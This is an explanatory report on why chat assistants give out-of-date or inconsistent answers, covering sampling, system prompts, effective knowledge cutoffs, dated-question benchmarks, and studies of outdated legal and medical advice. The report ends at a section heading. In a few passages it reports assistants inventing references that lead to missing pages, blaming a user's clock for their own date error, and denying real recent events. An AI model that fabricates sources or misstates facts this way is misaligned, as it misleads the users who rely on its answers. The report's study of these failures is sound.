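# Knowledge Cutoffs and Inconsistent Answers: Two Limits on the Reliability of Chat Assistants at Work

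## How a chat assistant produces an answer

A chat assistant is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to whatever a person types. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Lawyers, accountants, doctors and programmers now ask them things they would otherwise look up or ask a colleague. The way these programs work limits the reliability of their replies in two respects. An assistant learns from text that its maker gathered up to a certain date, so what it learned can be outdated. It can also answer the same question differently on different occasions.

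### Training and frozen weights

Every chat assistant is built on a large language model, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a computer works through an enormous collection of text and adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting what comes next. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with "Mary had a little lamb". The model receives "Mary" and assigns probabilities to the words that might follow. The computer compares these probabilities with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the weights to make "had" slightly more likely. It then repeats the process with "Mary had", and so on through the collection.

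A model picks up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. It predicts the end of a sentence about the lead actress in *Titanic* better if its weights somehow encode Kate Winslet's name. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* compares the result to a teacher who can explain a subject without reciting the books (though models do sometimes reproduce much-repeated passages word for word). Storing facts this way makes it hard to maintain currency, the degree to which answers match the facts at the time someone asks. The weights contain no entry for a given rule that an engineer could find and correct on the day the rule changes. And if the training data holds ten years of pages with the old rule and two weeks of pages with the new one, the model may still give the old rule, which is one reason its knowledge of a subject can lag well behind its official cutoff.

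A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on chosen examples and on people's rankings of alternative replies. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes this stage under fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers then freeze the weights, which do not change during conversations or over time. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, on trillions of tokens of text with a cutoff of June 2024. A firm that runs them in December 2026 is using weights that are two and a half years out of date.

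### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Anthropic says that a token averages about 3.5 English characters for Claude. OpenAI reports that its gpt-oss models generate text from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088 tokens.

To write a reply, the model takes all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. The random draw is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often it lands on something other than the likeliest token. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

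$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 three candidate tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. At 0.5 the same scores give about 91%, 7% and 2%, and at 2 they give 52%, 28% and 20%. At zero the formula is undefined, so the software takes the most likely token every time. Developers usually leave some randomness in because, as CSET explains, always choosing the most likely word can produce formulaic or repetitive text. This randomness also makes answers vary. OpenAI gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back", and says that the same question may get different answers.

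Most of this variation is harmless because it changes only the wording. It matters when a draw falls on the first token of a date, a dose or a section number, because every later token depends on the ones already written. A reply that has begun "The deadline is 31" will very probably go on to name a month with 31 days. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, which adds draws. In Claude Opus 5.5 this step is always on, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, and a setting called effort controls how deep the reasoning goes. More reasoning gives the model room to correct a mistake, but it also adds points where two runs (complete attempts at the same question) can diverge.

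Setting the temperature to zero reduces inconsistency but does not eliminate it. Anthropic warns that identical inputs can still produce different outputs. One cause is that servers process many customers' requests in batches, which can slightly alter the arithmetic. Developers also cannot always set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, notes in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports a temperature setting and that OpenRouter ignores any value a developer sends.

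### The model and the assistant

People use "ChatGPT" or "Claude" to mean either a model or the assistant built around it. The model is a set of frozen weights. The assistant is the product that assembles a body of text, called the context, runs the model on it and shows the user the result. The context includes the user's question, the conversation so far and a good deal of text that the user never sees. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users, states that all the information Claude can use comes from either training or the current context. Since the weights are frozen, any fact newer than the training text has to come from the context.

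The first thing in the context is usually the system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider. Anthropic publishes some of its own. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes one dated 1 September 2026, which gives the end of June 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge and has a slot that the app fills with the current date and time. The model's weights don't contain the current date, so without this line the model has to guess what "this year" means. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a poster writing as OpenAI staff said the company added a sentence stating the knowledge cutoff for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, because the model made more mistakes about events of the previous year without it.

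A system prompt can also include news. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, briefly describes these events and states that Claude knows of them "only from this notice". The notice fills one gap in the model's knowledge, but it too will go out of date if nobody revises it.

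Outsiders can see only part of this layer. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the published texts apply to some chats with web search turned off, that other chats use unpublished versions, and that no prompt updates reach developers who call the model directly. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that when he asked Fable 5.1 about its instructions, it listed extra blocks for memory, web search and other features, added according to what is switched on. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence alone, but this one fits what Anthropic says. So a researcher who tests a model through the developer interface is not testing quite the same system that an accountant uses in the app.

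The model that answers a question can also vary. In ChatGPT, it depends on the subscription, the chosen level of thinking and how much the user has already asked. ChatGPT automatically switches users on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 when they use up their weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Anthropic redirects some questions from its Fable models to Claude Opus 5 as a safeguard, on average in fewer than 5% of sessions. Switching models can also change the knowledge cutoff. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a cutoff of May 2026 for Opus 5, a month earlier than Fable 5.1's.

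### One question, followed through

In an invented example, a tax authority has for years accepted companies' annual returns until 31 October. In July 2026 it brings the deadline forward to 30 September. On 10 September an accountant asks a chat assistant which filing deadline applies to a client this year. The assistant's model has a June 2026 cutoff.

The app first puts the system prompt and the current date in front of the question. With the date, "this year" means 2026, but the model still has no information about what happened in July. The date can also make an old fact look current. If the day comes from the model's weights and the year comes from the prompt, the reply reads "31 October 2026".

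Next the app may add memory. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two kinds in ChatGPT: details the user has asked it to remember and information from past chats. If the accountant asked it last autumn to remember that this client files by 31 October, the old deadline is now in the context. When a colleague without that saved detail types the same words, the model receives a different text. When a long conversation has nearly filled the context, the Claude app replaces the conversation with a summary, which Anthropic cautions can drop details.

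The assistant then decides whether to search the web or answer from training alone. Anthropic says that Claude is more likely to search at a higher effort setting. A search does not guarantee a current answer. ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more queries, sometimes using saved memories, and OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* warns that the results can be incomplete, outdated or wrong. For example, an accounting firm's guide from March, headed "Deadlines for 2026", would match a query about those deadlines very well even if they had changed since.

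OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a configuration for organisations with strict data rules, in which the assistant searches OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of the live web. OpenAI promises no refresh schedule for any particular page, and the results may not show when it stored the copy. Users may also see no label telling them that this mode is on. The accountant could see the assistant search and follow its link to the tax authority's site, but still have an answer taken from the June version of the page.

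Finally, the model writes the reply. If nothing in the context mentions the change, the model probably assigns nearly all the probability to 31 October, and repeated runs will agree. If the context includes both the March guide and the July notice, the model may split the probability between two dates, and sampling can then determine which one the accountant reads. When a model writes the search query, that earlier text is sampled too, so two runs can send different queries and retrieve different pages.

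### Accuracy, consistency and currency

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Run-to-run consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of an identical prompt give answers with the same meaning, so "30 September" and "the last day of September" count as the same answer. Currency is whether an answer is up to date. An out-of-date answer to a question about the present is inaccurate, but an answer can also be inaccurate for other reasons, such as an arithmetic error.

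Suppose the accountant's question goes to four assistants, ten times each, on 10 September.

| Pattern | Ten answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right and repeatable | 30 September, ten times | 10 |
| Right only sometimes | 30 September six times; 30 November, which is the deadline for charities, four times | 6 |
| Repeatable but out of date | 31 October, ten times | 0 |
| Unstable and out of date | 31 October six times; 31 January, the deadline until 2019, four times | 0 |

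An assistant that always answers 30 September, the correct date, and one that always answers 31 October get the same perfect score on a test that measures only consistency. A test that measures only accuracy gives zero to both assistants that never answer 30 September, although one of them gives the same answer every time and the other does not. Accuracy scores also depend on the answer key, and one written in June would give full marks to the assistant that always answers 31 October and none to the one that is always right. Real assistants also give mixed answers, such as 30 September when they search and 31 October when they do not.

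An out-of-date answer was once right but has been superseded, while an invented answer, such as a date of 12 November that no authority ever set, was never right. The same sampling process produces both in the same confident prose, and only someone who knows the history of the rule can tell them apart. A newer source can correct an out-of-date answer, but an invented one may have no underlying fact to update. Out-of-date answers are probably harder to catch, because a quick check will find many old pages that agree with them.

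Anthropic instructs Fable 5.1 to handle the two situations differently. When a fact may have changed since the cutoff, the model should give the latest information it has, say that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. When it has no real basis for a name or a figure, it should say that it doesn't know. Both responses count as abstention, which includes warning that an answer may have changed as well as declining to give one. The Opus 5 prompt is stricter about over-the-counter medicines for children. If the model cannot find the product's label, Anthropic instructs it to give no dose from memory and only refer the user to the printed label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

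## Reported, reliable and effective knowledge cutoffs

A warning that a fact may have changed since the cutoff helps only if the cutoff is right for the subject of the question. Most providers publish one date per model, but a model's knowledge becomes sparse some time before that date, and earlier for some subjects than for others.

The reported cutoff is the date a provider publishes as the end of a model's training data. The reliable cutoff is Anthropic's term for the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable, and it can be earlier than the end of the training data. The effective cutoff is the date up to which a model knows a given source or subject. It differs from subject to subject and has to be found by testing the model. A model with a reported cutoff of June 2026 might have an effective cutoff of spring 2026 for a popular programming library but 2023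 for a small country's pension rules.

### What the providers publish

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the reference page for a model released on 1 September 2026, lists the reliable cutoff and the training data cutoff separately. Both are June 2026 for Fable 5.1, but they differ for other models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model still in Anthropic's main line-up when Fable 5.1 came out, has a reliable cutoff of February 2025. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data. A customer who saw only the later date would rely on the model's knowledge of five months that Anthropic does not present as reliable.

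In October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a June 2026 cutoff for every model in the main line-up: Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, whose product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists prices and test scores but no cutoff.

Even the training data has no single end date. Claude Opus 5 has a published cutoff of May 2026, but Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) describes a mixture of datasets with varying cutoffs, including some data that Anthropic collected as late as July 2026, the month it released the model. Anthropic does not specify which data came last. The latest data may be prompts and ratings for fine-tuning, which probably contain little news.

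OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a single cutoff date, 30 April 2026, with no separate date for reliable knowledge. OpenAI has since released a successor, which it presents in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, lists the new model's cutoff as 18 May 2026 and its release date as 17 November.

Google is the most open of the three about uneven knowledge. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a model card (a provider's summary of how it built and tested a model), gives a cutoff of March 2026. Google warns in the card that the model has updated information in some domains, but that its knowledge may stop at January 2025 in others. Google does not name the domains, so an accountant cannot tell which of the two dates, fourteen months apart, applies to tax. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card gave the same March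 2026 cutoff without this warning. Google's *Gemini models* also gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model in the same family, so Google may have added newer material on some subjects to an older base.

Some models have no published cutoff date. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable generally available model, to developers on 13 October 2026. A month later Temso, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, still listed the model's cutoff as unpublished.

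### The gap at release and afterwards

A model is already out of date when it is released, because the developer needs time to train and test it after the training data ends. The table below shows this gap in approximate whole months, counted from the published cutoff. Where a provider gives only a month, the count starts on the last day of that month.

| Model | Published cutoff | Released | Gap at release | Gap on 5 December 2026 |
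|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months | 10 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months | 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months | 7 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 6 months | 6½ months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, updated domains | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 5 months | 8 months |
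| Gemini 3.8 Flash, other domains | January 2025 | 2 September 2026 | 19 months | 22 months |

The dates for the older Fable model come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. The release date for GPT-6 Astra comes from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) and is when OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organisations. The release date for Gemini 3.8 Flash is the date of its card in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

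Since the weights are frozen, the gap grows by a day every day:

$$\text{gap today} = \text{gap at release} + \text{time since release}$$

Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5.1 available until at least 1 September 2027. By then its knowledge will be 14 months old, up from about two months at launch, and the average over that year of service will have been about eight months. AWS promises in its cloud service listing, *GPT-6 Astra*, to keep that model available until at least 8 September 2027, when its knowledge will be more than 16 months old. Businesses that build a model into their own software often keep using it for as long as the provider allows.

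Moving to each new model reduces the gap, but by widely varying amounts. Someone who always used the newest Fable model had a gap of four months on 9 June 2026, which grew to seven months by the end of August. Switching to Fable 5.1 the next day cut it to two months. Someone who moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in November gained only 18 days of newer knowledge, although the models came out two and a half months apart.

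All of these figures are based on the assumption that the published cutoff date applies to the subject in question, but Google says it may not for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Measuring an effective cutoff with dated documents

Cheng, Marone and colleagues introduced the idea of an effective cutoff in *Dated Data* (2024). The paper opens with the example of a person who asks a model for tax advice. The developer advertises a cutoff of 2023, but the model's version of the tax code is from 2022. To detect such mismatches without seeing the training data, the researchers took documents that exist in many dated versions and measured which version each model predicted best.

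Their measure is perplexity. A researcher feeds a model an existing text and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave them probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, its perplexity on the text is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right) = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}$$

A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Low perplexity means the model predicted the text well, often because it saw that text, or something very like it, in training.

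In an invented example, a web page says "The fee is £30" in its 2021 version, "The fee is £40" in 2023 and "The fee is £50" in 2025. Each sentence counts as four tokens. The model gives the first three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 in every version, so only the probability of the amount can differ between versions.

| Version | Amount | Probability of the amount | Perplexity of the sentence |
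|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £30 | 0.25 | 2.24 |
| 2023 | £40 | 0.50 | 1.88 |
| 2025 | £50 | 0.05 | 3.34 |

For 2023, the calculation is (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5)<sup>−1/4</sup>, or 0.08<sup>−1/4</sup>, which is about 1.88. The model fits the 2023 version best, even if its developer reports a cutoff in 2025.

One sentence proves little, because a page can become easier or harder to predict for reasons unrelated to dates. Cheng and colleagues therefore collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, then averaged the middle 95% of the results for each month to exclude oddities such as an article that had become a redirect for a few weeks. Models split text into tokens differently, so their raw perplexities are not comparable. The researchers rescaled each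 model's monthly averages from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). If the invented fee page belonged to a collection with yearly averages of 12.0, 10.8, 10.0, 10.6 and 11.4 for 2021 to 2025, the rescaled values would be 1, 0.4, 0, 0.3 and 0.7. The collection's effective cutoff would be 2023, the year with the lowest value.

Perplexity has to be interpreted differently for news articles, because a newspaper publishes new articles instead of rewriting old ones. For news, the month in which perplexity starts to rise indicates the cutoff. The researchers used 500 *New York Times* articles a month from January 2016 to July 2020 and tested only models whose web data ended in 2020. Perplexity rose in early 2020, which is consistent with the reported dates.

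The Wikipedia results were less consistent. Three families of models trained on a public collection called the Pile fitted the March 2020 versions best, which matches the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama, a newer family, fitted versions from mid-2019 best, although the copy in its training data was from March 2023, nearly four years later. Larger and smaller models within a family had their lowest perplexity at the same date, so limited model size did not cause the lag.

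The method measures how well a model predicts the opening of an article, not how it answers questions. A model that predicts the 2019 version best may still know some facts from 2022. The method also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to a text, which developers of closed models often withhold.

### Why the knowledge lags behind the data

Cheng and colleagues could look for causes because the developers of several of these models had published their training data. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article by Ai2, the non-profit laboratory that developed one of those models, OLMo, quotes Marone on this point. The team also tried the method on some closed models but could not verify the findings. The researchers indexed nearly four trillion tokens of the published data, searched them for copies of the Wikipedia articles and matched each copy to the monthly version it most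 resembled.

Web crawls are one cause. Most developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that releases large batches of web pages, and a batch from 2023 contains a great deal of older text. Some websites copy Wikipedia articles and never update them, so a crawler can collect a 2016 version of an article in 2023, and the batch's date doesn't show the article's age. In RedPajama's training data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, even though the developers had deliberately added a recent copy of Wikipedia.

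The other cause is that developers remove duplicates imperfectly. Their software often misses copies that differ in trivial ways. The researchers found two copies of a passage from the Qing dynasty article that differed only in their footnote numbers and, in another collection, two documents that differed only in spacing. Old versions have had years to spread across the web, so many near-copies of them remain, while the newest version may appear once.

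A comparison of two sets of Pythia models supports this explanation. The first set was trained on the full Pile, whose developers had deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. These models show a sharp minimum at that date. The second set was trained on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed, including the deliberate ones. These models had an earlier effective cutoff because stray old copies from the web made up a larger share of the remaining text. The effective cutoff therefore depends on the number of copies of each version as well as the date of the newest one, and a developer can shift it by repeating the version it wants the model to learn.

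Even with perfectly clean data, a model would learn less about recent events, because people have not yet written much about them. A court ruling from the last month before a cutoff appears in some news reports. A ruling from five years earlier also appears in textbook chapters, later judgments that cite it, law-firm guides and exam questions, which give the model more chances to learn it. For the same reason, a model would know more about a given month if its developer collected the data a year later.

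The models in this study were released between 2021 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, and developers may have got better at cleaning data since. But the raw training data is partly the same, since Anthropic lists Common Crawl among the sources for Opus 5. Google's warning about Gemini 3.8 Flash also shows that cutoffs were still uneven in September 2026.

### LLMLagBench

Asking dated questions works on any model that can reply, including closed ones. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, built such a test at the University of Łódź. They gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them and checked the drafts by hand. They kept 1,713 questions, about seven for each week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. For example, they rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo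 in 2021 but accepted one about the date of an actor's death.

Each model received all the questions and was told not to speculate and to write "I don't know" where necessary. Another language model scored the replies from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer. Its scores on a sample of 500 questions agreed closely with those of two human judges (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 and 0.83). The researchers then sorted each model's scores by date and used an algorithm to find changepoints, the dates at which the average shifts. The algorithm divides the series into stretches within which scores stay close to their average, and a penalty for each extra division keeps it from marking a changepoint at every week of low scores.

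Some models' scores hold steady until around the published cutoff and then fall. xAI's Grok 4 averaged about 1.7 until late 2024. Its score then fell in two closely spaced steps, while the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 6.5% to 77%. xAI gives its cutoff as November 2024.

More than half of the 35 models, however, had two or more changepoints. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The last drop matches Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025, but the first comes nearly two years before it. Gemma 3 27B had drops in February 2023 and May 2024, while Google's stated cutoff for it is August 2024. gpt-oss-120b had only one drop, in September 2023, nine or ten months before OpenAI's stated cutoff of mid-2024. It still answered two thirds of the questions about later events, mostly wrongly.

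| Model | Provider's date | Date the model itself gave | Changepoints found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
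| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | None published | November 2024 | February 2023, July 2024 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the partial cutoffs may correspond to stages of training, with a large first stage on data up to early 2023 and then a smaller amount of newer text. That is possible, but in their results eleven models from nine companies have their first changepoint on 19 or 26 February 2023, and it would be odd for nine training schedules to agree to within a week. A shared cause, such as a change in the public web text available to all the models, seems at least as likely. The questions may also have become harder around that date, although Grok 4 shows no drop there.

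Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 28.7% of the questions before February 2023 and 46.8% in the middle period. If a refusal scores zero, its average on the questions it did answer was about 1.75 in both periods (1.25 ÷ 0.713 and 0.93 ÷ 0.532), so its answers were just as accurate in the middle period. The model may have declined more often because it recognised that it knew less about those months, or its training may have made it cautious about recent events that it did know. The researchers acknowledge that a model may refuse questions about a period its training data covers.

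Lucky guesses and scoring errors matter less. Some questions, such as who won a tennis semi-final, have only two possible answers, and the scoring model sometimes accepted a plausible wrong reply. But when the researchers examined one model's answers to 252 questions about events after its cutoff, only 20 had received full marks, too few to hide the drop. A larger limitation for professional users is that the questions come from general news. A model whose knowledge of the news extends to December 2024 may still have an older version of the building regulations.

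### Asking the model for its cutoff

Temso recommends asking a model directly as the first step in finding its cutoff. The LLMLagBench results contradict Temso's claim that most models answer accurately. Sonnet 4 gave a date nine months before the one Anthropic reports, Grok 4 was about a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b was almost three years too early. Kimi K2 and Mistral Medium 3.1 erred in the other direction, giving dates some months later than the last changepoint in their scores. The results list two different answers for Gemini 2.0 Flash, September 2021 and 2023.

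A model has no record of when its developer gathered the training text, so the cutoff date it reports can come from several sources, including text about other models. September 2021 was the cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and many copies of its conversations have since appeared on the web. That probably explains why gpt-oss-120b gave the same month, although its scores show knowledge of events from two years later. A model may also report too early a cutoff because its training data contains little text about the most recent months.

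Developers can correct the cutoff an assistant states with examples during fine-tuning or with a line in the system prompt, as Anthropic does for Fable 5.1. The assistant then usually gives the right reported cutoff, but it is repeating the provider's figure, so the reply adds no evidence about the model's knowledge of any particular subject.

Temso also suggests asking about an event with a known date, which is better but can still mislead. The system prompt for Opus 5, which Willison reproduces, includes the notice about the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026. A user who asked about that suspension would get a correct answer and might conclude that the model's knowledge runs to June, a month past its cutoff. An answer found by web search would mislead in the same way. A more informative check is to ask about several dated changes in the user's own field, with web search turned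 off.

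## Out-of-date answers in professional work

Old knowledge causes several kinds of error at work, and a user can notice only some of them from the answer alone.

### Kinds of error

In law, tax and medicine, the typical error is to state a rule that has since been replaced. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of a German tenant who objects by email to a notice ending the tenancy in February 2025. An email has been enough since 1 January 2025, but before then such an objection needed a handwritten signature. A model that learned the earlier wording will tell the landlord's lawyer that the objection is invalid. It may even cite the right section of the Civil Code, but the lawyer cannot tell from the answer that the section has changed.

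An answer can also leave out events after the training data ended. A report on a supplier can look complete even though it omits last month's bankruptcy. Sometimes the model invents material to fill the gap. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a coding assistant that offered to add references for some statements about a war. Only by opening the links did the user discover that they all led to missing pages, and the assistant explained that 2026 was in the future.

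An assistant may write code that calls a function since removed from a software library. In *Ever had Cursor confidently write a deprecated API?*, a developer reports giving Claude Opus 4.8 about 15 tasks for each of several toolkits and running a compiler on the results. The model scored 80 out of 100 on version 7 of Prisma, a database toolkit, because it still wrote setup code that version 7 had removed. Such code looks fine to a reader, but the compiler rejects it within seconds. There is no such automatic check when an assistant recommends a withdrawn medicine.

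A model's error about today's date is obvious when the answer states the year, but much harder to spot inside a calculation. In December 2026, it is too late to bring a claim that dates from May 2023 and has a three-year limitation period, but a model that takes the year to be 2025 will count the claim as in time. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a forum thread from spring 2025, describes a case in which a user's script printed dates in 2025 and the model attributed them to a wrong clock on the user's computer. When the model was given the correct date, its reply cited an "internal system clock" showing 2024, although a model has no clock. Another user, who was trying to fix a fault in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, reported looking for a date error because the assistant's answers repeatedly claimed there was one.

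An assistant may deny that a recent event happened, as some did in January 2026 after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anyone who has read the news will notice the error, but a person who asks because they are unsure may accept the denial.

Out-of-date answers are harder to catch when they are well written. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several models' answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well written.

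### The COVID-19 guideline study

The Infectious Diseases Society of America revised its COVID-19 treatment guideline repeatedly during the pandemic. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, a 2025 study, compared version 5.0.0, dated 25 August 2021, with version 11.0.0, dated 26 June 2023. It used the recommendations that differed to generate 363 multiple-choice questions automatically. OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's LLaMA models answered the same questions with identical prompts and with settings meant to remove randomness.

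GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose cutoffs fall before June 2023, scored significantly lower than the others. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, which have later cutoffs, all scored above 90%. The researchers concluded that scores improved because of the period the data covers, not just the number of parameters.

The design does not separate the age of a model's training data from the model's ability. The two models with old data are also the two weakest. LLaMA-3.3-70B has newer data than LLaMA-2-13B, but it also has more than five times as many parameters. A weak model would probably do worse even on a guideline that had never changed, and questions about unchanged recommendations would have measured how much worse. Suppose an old model scored 60% on changed recommendations and 85% on unchanged ones, and a new model scored 92% and 95%. The old model would trail by 32 points on the changed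 recommendations and by 10 on the unchanged ones, so only about 22 points would be due to old data.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored similarly even though GPT-5 is the more capable model, which gives the researchers some support. But scores above 90% leave little room for a difference. The cutoffs are also uncertain. The extended version, *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?* (2026), describes them as "assumed" and adds that users may trust fluent answers too much.

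Across medicine as a whole, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy declined gradually the more recent the guideline was, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* uses 721 questions built from real changes between successive versions of many clinical guidelines. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong options and "I don't know". COVID-19 treatment is probably an exception to the gradual pattern because people wrote so much about it so quickly. GPT-4o, which scored above 90% on the COVID-19 questions, chose the current recommendation only 45% of the time on the guideline questions.

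| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Other wrong option | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% |

The remaining replies were invalid. If a model picked its wrong options at random, a third of them would be the outdated one. The outdated option accounts for 55% of wrong choices for Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and 84% for GPT-5. More capable models seem to avoid most of the other errors but still make the out-of-date ones, although models may also favor the outdated option because it was once real advice.

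GPT-4o scored low mostly because it often chose "I don't know". On the questions it answered, it picked the current advice 71% of the time, the same as GPT-4.1. Out of every hundred questions, it gave outdated advice on 9 fewer than GPT-4.1, but it also gave current advice on 26 fewer.

### Amended and repealed law

A better way to isolate the effect of old data is to keep the model the same and change the text it is given. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair did this with German law, using provisions amended after 1 November 2024 from six statutes, including the Income Tax Act and the general tax code. For each amendment, a language model wrote a case in which the old and new versions should lead to different results. Two senior law students and a lawyer checked the cases, and 115 questions of this type remained.

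ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered first from training alone, then with software that retrieved only provisions in force on the date of the case. Some results below are ranges because the researchers tried two retrieval methods. Another model graded the answers, and its grades agreed closely with a legal expert's on a sample of 192. The percentages count only answers with full marks.

| Measure | ChatGPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
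|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome, from training alone | 40.0% | 24.3% |
| Correct version of the law, from training alone | 13.9% | 5.2% |
| Correct outcome, with the statute text | 83.5% | 83.5–87.0% |
| Correct version of the law, with the statute text | 73.0–74.8% | 70.4–71.3% |

The models could evidently do most of the legal reasoning once they had the right text. Retrieval also helps in a way unrelated to age, by giving the model the exact wording. But removing the date filter for a subset of the questions reduced accuracy substantially, so having the right version mattered too.

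Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, such as lawful or unlawful, so random guessing would get about half of those right. Using only their training, both models did worse than that, which suggests they were applying the old rule. Neither got full marks for legal reasoning on any question. The prompt included an instruction to say when there was too little information. Claude did so 22 times and ChatGPT never did.

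Lawyers and accountants also work on past years, so newer training data does not solve every problem of this kind. Prior and colleagues describe an auditor whose negligence in March 2020 cost a company €1.2 million. At the time, the law capped liability at €1 million. The cap is now €1.5 million, so a model that applies current law will wrongly award the full amount. On 113 questions that required an older version of one provision, ChatGPT-5.2 reached the correct outcome 50% of the time from training alone, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 35% of the time. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) also reports that models frequently apply newer provisions where earlier ones govern. In medicine, when Guan and colleagues asked models what a named older guideline recommended, the models were 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on the current one. Models seem to learn several versions of a rule without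 reliably learning when each one applied.

### Software libraries

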